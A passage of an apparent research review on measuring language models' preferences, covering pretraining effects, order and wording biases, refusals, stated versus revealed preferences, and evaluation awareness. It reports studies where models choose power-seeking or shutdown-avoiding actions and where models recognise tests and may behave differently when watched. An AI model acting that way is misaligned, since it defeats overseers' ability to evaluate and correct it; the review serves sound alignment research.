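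To check this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made new pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. They then trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. When the pairs favoured support, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, changed almost nothing. Post-training can therefore change a model's stances greatly, depending on the data and the method.

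The figures for the base models are less certain because a base model's text that goes off topic after "Response:" might be counted as neutral, making the model's later change of stance look larger or smaller than it was. Bhatia and colleagues also set aside the question of how much pretraining contributes. Their experiments show that post-training can overwrite a model's initial answers, but not whether those answers came from a preference.

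Liu and colleagues found that models with the same score can behave differently because of earlier training. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B in two stages on political survey answers, using different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions. Some copies started out balanced, some Democratic and some Republican, but the researchers selected only copies that were balanced after the second stage. They then told the models to disregard earlier instructions and pick the answer of the party they leaned slightly away from. Copies that had been balanced throughout switched their answers on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had started out Republican or Democratic switched on only 7% and 5%, respectively.

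So two models can give the same answers even though a prompt changes one model's answers much more easily than the other's. If pretraining leaves similar traces, measuring an assistant's preferences may not show what remains from its base model. Liu and colleagues couldn't test this because the first stage in their experiment was post-training.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring tradeoffs. It uses a psychological model of polite speech in which a speaker gives different weights to competing goals, such as honesty and kindness when judging a friend's bad poem. The researchers estimated these weights for open models during reinforcement learning and found large shifts early in training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset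 or the training method. This is evidence that pretraining influences how an assistant balances goals, although the weights may describe the speaker it is imitating rather than the assistant itself.

### Changing the text that a base model reads

Comparing Gemma with Llama can't show what caused their differences, because their developers made many different choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the main corpus. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of additional documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

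They then asked what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The harmful option always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose it. The researchers had generated the additional documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

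| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions matched to the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions about situations they did not describe. The documents about harmful AI had a small effect on questions about the situations they described and none on the others. The base models could answer multiple-choice questions because Tice and colleagues had included a billion tokens of them near the end of pretraining. They tested each question with eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the options.

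All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data, so the effect of the pretraining text lasted through post-training. But the model trained on text about harmful AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data, so the effects of pretraining and post-training do not simply add. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about people misusing AI rather than AI systems pursuing power, and more relevant examples might have reduced the differences.

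This experiment is the best evidence that prediction alone can determine how a model chooses, because the model's choices changed when the researchers changed the text. It also fits the view that base models simulate characters, since every question was about an AI assistant and the added documents described how AI systems behave. A model that had learned to expect cooperative AI characters would give the same answers without any preference of its own. Because the questions had no amounts to vary, they can show that a model's character avoids seizing resources, but not how much benefit would change that choice. The experiment also can't show how much the results vary by chance, because the researchers trained each version only once.

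### How pure are recent base models?

A base model may have learned some preferences from AI assistants before its own post-training began. Qwen2's pretraining data, for example, included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Web pages written since the release of ChatGPT also contain many chatbot replies. A model trained to predict these replies has still trained only on prediction, but other models' post-training shaped the replies.

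Text written by a model may pass on the model's preferences even if it never mentions them. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller base models from several families on politically slanted models' answers to ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems. In every combination they tried, the smaller models leaned further towards a group when the answers came from a model that leaned towards it than when they came from a model with the opposite slant.

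*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a similar effect with even less informative text. The researchers trained a base model to favour an animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those numbers. In 97% of runs, the copy gave the animal a higher probability than any control model, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and been trained on their data in a different order, the second model exceeded every control in only 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Chatbot text in pretraining is therefore a source of contamination, but an effect this weak between unrelated models probably can't explain a whole ranking of outcomes.

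Older models largely avoid the problem. Pythia was trained on a collection of text published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. But older and smaller models are worse at following a choice between two described outcomes, so researchers have to weigh the benefit of training data that predates ChatGPT against the model's ability to do the test.

### Do models agree because they read the same text?

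Mazeika and colleagues suggest that assistants' utilities converge because the assistants share pretraining data. They support this by analogy with the way large models come to represent facts similarly. Pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues make the suggestion plausible by showing that text about a subject can shape a model's later choices about it.

Some evidence also supports the rival explanation, similar post-training. Alpaca and WildChat both contain replies from OpenAI's models, and Bhatia and colleagues found that models quickly adopt the stances in such datasets.

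Some of the apparent convergence may also come from better measurement. Suppose two models have exactly the same underlying utilities, but inconsistent answers add independent errors to the fitted ones. The expected correlation between the fitted utilities is

correlation = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true utilities and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If the errors have a tenth of the variance of the utilities, it is 0.91. More capable models answer more consistently, so their utilities would look more similar even if nothing about their values had changed.

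Models do not always become more similar as they get larger. When Christian and colleagues compared assistant versions of Gemma and Llama with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, Llama favoured "freedom" and Gemma favoured "love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with size. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, since two models can agree about most of 500 outcomes and still differ on one question. Larger models may also give their favourite answer more confidently, which would widen the gap. Neither study shows whether the utilities of base models converge.

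### The missing experiment

The most direct test would present the same outcomes to a base model and to the assistant trained from it, then fit utilities to each model's choices. A literature search in December 2026 found no such study, though one may exist. In the closest result, Ajayi and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Base's choices usually favored improvements in an outcome, but they did not compare a full set of the base model's utilities with the assistant's.

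The experiment would not need an unusual amount of data. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used a median of about 9,100 answers for each model and subject to fit utilities to between 136 and 168 outcomes. The paper also checked that saving more members of the same group received a higher utility, which would be a useful first test for a base model. If utilities don't rise with the number of lives saved, the model may not be responding to the question at all.

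Researchers would first have to teach the base model the answer format without teaching it values, perhaps by briefly training it on multiple-choice arithmetic. They could then measure the logits with the options in both orders, and repeat the measurements at several points during post-training. The outcomes should include different amounts of two goods, so that the results show at what amounts the model switches its choice, as well as how it ranks the outcomes. If the base model switched at nearly the same amounts as the assistant, these tradeoffs probably came from learning to predict text. If the base model's choices were too noisy to fit, it might lack preferences or it might not understand the task, and a probe might help to tell which.

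A match between the two models would not show whose preferences they were. The researchers would also need to present the same choices as the words of different characters, and in text with no particular speaker. If the switch points stayed the same whoever was speaking, and differed from those of the people who write such text, that would be much better evidence that the preference belongs to the network.

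## Why outputs can hide or distort a preference

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it would still rely on the models' answers, which can depend on many things besides how a model ranks the options. Some of these influences make a model appear to have a preference it lacks, while others hide one it has. Nearly all the evidence about these influences comes from post-trained models.

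### Order

Suppose a model chooses x over y 95% of the time when x comes first and 15% of the time when x comes second. The average over the two orders is 55%, which looks like a mild preference for x.

Buchanan and Foster's correction for label bias also works here, once we convert each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *DIAL* (2026), a paper on language models that judge other models' answers, uses a formula of this kind:

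log-odds of x over y = (s_x − s_y) + b if x comes first

log-odds of x over y = (s_x − s_y) − b if x comes second

Here s_x and s_y are scores for the content of the options, and b is the model's bias toward whichever option comes first. In the example, 95% gives log-odds of 2.94 and 15% gives −1.73. Half their sum, about 0.6, is the effect of content, and half their difference, about 2.3, is the effect of position. Without the bias, the model would choose x about 65% of the time. The average of 55% therefore understates the preference and hides that position matters almost four times as much as content.

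The formula can work even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose x comes before y in one question, y before z in another, and z before x in a third. If the bias is the same for every pair, the scores cancel when we add the log-odds of choosing the first option in each question, leaving 3b.

Biases of this size are common. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models favour text written by models. The order of the options alone decided between 8% and 84% of the comparisons in a run, with a median of 40%. It decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. As a result, Llama seemed to favour its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less than the others. This difference almost disappeared among comparisons where Llama gave the same answer in both orders.

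Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders of the options. They argue that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

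The example shows that content can outweigh order, but GPT-4o may still have had a preference at $3,000, because a fixed bias toward the first option would produce the same answers. At a temperature near zero, a bias of 2.3 hides any smaller content effect, even one that would make an unbiased model choose x 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. The better predictions don't answer the question either, because averaging removes much of the bias whatever its cause.

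The order of the options also shifts the switch point, the amount of money at which a model stops choosing the other option. GPT-4o switched from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money came first, and between $3,000 and $10,000 when it came second. Using only one order would therefore give a misleading price for the car. If the bias is constant, the unbiased switch point lies between the two measured ones, so testing both orders at every amount gives a better estimate.

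### Wording and response format

Swapping the options doesn't correct for other features of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five assistants 180 survey questions with four-point answer scales. They then reversed the scales, or asked for the answer in words instead of as a number. Answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries among human respondents. In another experiment, assistants rated job application letters whose styles contrasted on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six.

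Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they reworded the questions. This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' results, but Mazeika's team compared rankings of very different outcomes, after averaging over both orders of the options. Khan's team examined answers to individual questions, where a model may lean only slightly one way.

*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. With "do nothing" fixed at zero, each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models. The sizes of the ratings differed considerably, and for some tasks the confidence intervals for the two formats did not overlap. Free text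 also let the models reason and decline to choose, so the cause of the difference is unclear. An exchange rate depends on the sizes of the ratings as well as their signs, so it could change with the format even if the model still likes and dislikes the same tasks.

The same experiment tested whether ratings add up when a model has to do two tasks in a row. The rating of a sequence generally rose with the sum of the ratings of its tasks, but Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing and sequences of those same tasks below it. Its ratings of single tasks therefore don't reliably predict how it values larger amounts of work.

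Describing the same decision as a different kind of activity can have larger effects. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open assistants play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Most models split the money almost evenly. When the prompt presented the decision as a currency exchange, the models shifted towards keeping more. Changing from the first person to the third also affected their choices.

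Cook and colleagues analysed the divisions with a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which treats fairness as a tradeoff. For a player who keeps x dollars out of 100, where x is at least 50, the utility is

U = x − β(2x − 100)

A player who keeps x of the 100 dollars is ahead by 2x − 100 dollars, and β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Once the player is ahead, each extra dollar kept changes their utility by 1 − 2β. If β is 0.6, the player does best by splitting the money evenly, and if β is 0.4, by keeping all of it. A change in wording that moved β slightly could therefore change the division completely, so we can't reliably infer how much the attitude changed from how much the behaviour did.

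A shift towards self-interest may also be reasonable. People don't usually expect generosity in a currency exchange, so a chooser with stable values could treat it differently from a gift. This explanation works less well for the change from first to third person, unless the model treats the two versions as being about different people.

### Weak and strong preferences

Daniel Paleka, whom Nottingham quotes in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, distinguishes strong from weak preferences in language models. A strong preference persists across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing. A weak preference is a tendency that appears in the average over many trials but flips under different conditions.

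Strength in this sense differs from decisiveness. A model that chose x 55% of the time in either order and every wording would have a slight but strong preference. The model that chose x 95% of the time in one order and 15% in the other has a weak preference, although its average is also 55%. Utilities fitted only to the averages can't distinguish these models, so researchers would also need to report the range of results across conditions.

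Nottingham doubts that utility functions describe language models usefully, partly because the models' outputs are random, but randomness alone is compatible with a random utility model. The more serious problem is that, given the same options, a model's probabilities can favour x in one prompt and y in another.

### No way to express indifference

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. If the model picks at random, 20 answers will split 12 to 8, or more unevenly, about half the time. Random answers won't produce a consistent ranking of hundreds of outcomes, but a tie-breaking rule could. For example, a model that always chose the country whose name comes first in the alphabet would rank all countries without cycles, even if it valued their people equally.

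Khan and colleagues tested whether a neutral option would change GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives in different countries. They asked it about every pair of eleven countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. They conclude that such answers are largely a product of how researchers ask the question.

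GPT-4o might be indifferent, in which case the forced choice shows only how it breaks ties. Post-training might instead have taught it to claim neutrality about human lives whenever it can, and the neutral option would then hide a ranking. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

Varying the number of lives would help show what a "No preference" answer means. If a model values people in two countries equally, it should save two people from either country rather than one from the other. If it values people in the first country ten times as much, it should save one of them rather than two from the second. A model that still chose "No preference" between two people from one country and one from the other would be declining to compare the lives, because if it valued them equally it would save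 the two.

Models often give neutral answers when allowed to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. They also used 3,000 dilemmas to infer how each model ranked the same values in concrete situations.

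| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither test | Varied greatly between models |
| Only when comparing values directly | Higher for many models, rising from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tests | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers in the direct comparisons improved their match with the dilemmas because it removed pairs on which the model had no firm preference. Allowing them in the dilemmas too left some models with too few decisive answers to rank the values reliably. Where neutral answers were allowed also affected whether more capable models seemed more consistent. Across sixteen models, the rank correlation between capability and consistency was 0.58 when only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers, and −0.2 when neither format did.

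Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of their rankings, but recommend that future methods model them explicitly. "Depends" in particular may be the right answer for a chooser who makes tradeoffs, because whether honesty matters more than privacy can depend on how much of each is at stake. A question that names only the two values doesn't specify those amounts.

### Stated and revealed preferences

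Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal. The two can differ in an assistant because developers train it to talk about values in approved ways, and this training may not change every choice. A model may therefore deny having a ranking that its choices show.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles, rephrased each in ten ways, and paired them with concrete cases. Their simplest measure is how often a model endorses a principle in general minus how often it follows the principle in the cases. If a model endorses it in nine out of ten rephrasings and follows it in five out of ten cases, the difference is 0.4. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

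Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, although it was asked to pick an answer. It did choose in concrete cases. Gu and colleagues suspect that training made the model avoid endorsing explicit principles that people might criticise. A researcher who asked only general questions could wrongly conclude that the model had no preferences on these subjects.

Asking a model to explain its choice may not reveal the preference behind it. GPT-4.1 first played Peter, who had to choose between a very attractive woman and a woman of average appearance with a higher income, and it chose the more attractive one. When it played Kate, who had the same choice between two men, it chose the man with the higher income. It explained that Kate would want a compatible partner, but it never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed.

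Some of the measured differences may come from comparing different questions. Gu and colleagues first asked whether people in general value attractiveness over money when they choose a partner, which is a question of fact. In the concrete cases, they asked what Peter and Kate would choose. A model could answer, without contradiction, that most people value looks more and that Kate would not.

A difference between a model's stated principle and its choices can also be evidence of a tradeoff. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people, it kept the car on course. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the principle. But someone who weighs the number of lives saved against the wrong of actively killing could swerve into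 one person but not two, and couldn't express that tradeoff in a yes-or-no answer about the principle.

Stated and revealed preferences don't always diverge. Slama and colleagues found that all five of their models had highly consistent preferences across two independent methods. The options were specific organisations and other entities, which leave less room for interpretation than "fairness" or "privacy", so it seems best to ask about the same specific options in both tests. Putting a model's principles in the prompt is less promising. When Mahajan and colleagues did this with each model's own stated ranking, its choices in the dilemmas often matched the ranking less well than before, and consistently so for Claude models.

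### Refusals

When a model refuses to choose, the fitted utilities depend on how researchers treat the refusal. Suppose researchers ask a model 100 times to choose between a harmful task and a harmless one. It refuses 35 times, picks the harmful task 13 times and picks the harmless one 52 times. The table shows the difference in utility that Thurstone's model would give for this pair if both variances were 1.

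| Treatment of refusals | Recorded rate for the harmful task | Utility of the harmful task minus the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20% | −1.19 |
| Count them as choices of the harmless task | 13% | −1.59 |
| Count them as ties | 30.5% | −0.72 |

The same behaviour thus gives a difference more than twice as large under one rule as under another. Leaving refusals out is accurate only if the missing choices would have resembled the rest. This is unlikely, because a model probably refuses most often when it most dislikes a task, so the remaining data would make harmful tasks look more acceptable to the model than they are.

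*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports signs of this problem in GPT-OSS-120B, a post-trained model. The model refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal questions, and 26% on requests to manipulate models. Probes predicted the fitted utilities of these safety-related tasks better when researchers left the topic out of the probes' training data than when they included it, although training on a topic normally helps a probe predict it. Refusals probably made the utilities on these topics unreliable, so including them trained the probes on inaccurate utilities.

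One remedy is to add a "do nothing" option and fit a utility to it, as the experiment with Haiku and GPT-5 mini did. This showed which tasks a model ranked below doing nothing. It is less useful for ranking the disliked tasks against each other, because when both options were harmful and the models could answer freely, they often rejected both, which left very wide confidence intervals. The structured format forced the models to choose one, but that choice may have been only a tie-break.

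### Whose preference an answer expresses

A clear and stable answer doesn't show whether the preference it expresses belongs to the network, the default Assistant or a character that the prompt suggests. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 why a colleague who contributed 5% less than others would insist on equal bonuses. It said the colleague wanted more money. When the prompt made GPT-4.1 the one who contributed less, it said performance is hard to measure. People often judge themselves more kindly than others, so a model could give both answers by predicting what each speaker would say, without having any view about bonuses.

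Less obvious roles can also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues had models assess the same application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions, although the researchers had expected it to make no difference. In the dictator game, by contrast, Cook and colleagues found that giving the model a persona had only a limited effect, while redescribing the game reliably changed the result. A persona's influence therefore seems to depend on the decision.

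A mixture of characters can also look like one character with a slight preference. A model might choose x over y 55% of the time because it plays a character who always chooses x in 55% of conversations and one who always chooses y in the rest. If an experimenter asked twice in the same conversation, this model would give the same answer both times, but a single character with a 55% chance of choosing x each time would repeat its answer only about half the time.

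An assistant may repeat itself just to stay consistent, so Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for every prompt. A better follow-up question would be about a different choice on which the two characters disagree. If people who write about mountains also tend to drink tea, and choosing a mountain holiday over a beach holiday made the model more likely to choose tea over coffee, that would suggest a change of character rather than repetition.

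Chawla and colleagues found an apparent mixture of several preference orderings in most of the assistants they tested. They randomised the options' labels, so a bias towards the letter "A" can't explain the result.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may answer as it thinks a good model should. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

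A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to look for an effect in the model's internal states. The investigator found states linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of these effects.

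Models may find choice experiments especially easy to recognise, because few users ask an assistant to choose between a kayak and a fall in global poverty. When Haiku had to choose between two harmful tasks, it sometimes replied that the requests seemed designed to test it. Cook and colleagues found that when a game resembled a well-known experiment, models referred to economic research in their written reasoning. Such a model may be giving the answer it learned from the literature.

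Cook and colleagues also describe a study by Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when it could infer that its answers might be judged. In a choice experiment, the same tendency would exaggerate a model's concern for others and hide preferences that people might disapprove of.

If a model suspects it is being tested in almost every case, an experiment provides almost no information about what it does when it doesn't. Suppose it chooses x 55% of the time overall and suspects a test in 96% of cases. Its rate of choosing x in those cases must be between 53% and 57%, but in the other 4% it could be anything from zero to 100%. Repeating the question would make the overall figure more precise but wouldn't narrow that last range.

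Experimenters could place the choice inside ordinary work, such as allocating a budget, where there are fewer signs of a test. They could also weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its switch points change. If they don't, test awareness probably has little effect on those choices, provided that the intervention worked and didn't disturb anything else.

### What logits and activations can reveal

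With logits, one run for each order of the options is enough to calculate a content effect that a stronger position effect would hide in sampled answers. Logits also show the probability of replies other than "A" and "B", such as the first word of a refusal, which a count of valid answers leaves out.

But the logits come from the same prompt as the answer, so if the wording, the assigned character or the suspicion of a test affects the answer, it affects the logits too. A model that has learned to deny a preference will give the denial a high logit. Buchanan and Foster read logits directly and still found that adding an inferior third portfolio changed the strength of preference between the other two. Also, developers of closed models often don't provide logits.

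Researchers can record a model's activations while it reads a single option, which avoids order effects and doesn't require the model to choose or refuse. Activations can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its outputs never mention it.

However, most preference probes are trained on utilities fitted to a model's choices. Errors in those utilities can pass into the probe, as errors from refusals probably did with GPT-OSS-120B. Probe readings also change with the character the model is playing, so they don't settle whose preference it is. And if the model suspected a test when it made its choices, the probe may learn to predict how it chooses when it suspects one.

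Base models avoid some of these problems because nobody has trained them to refuse requests or deny having preferences, although they may imitate assistants that do. They still have a strong bias toward the first option, which makes their preferences harder to measure.
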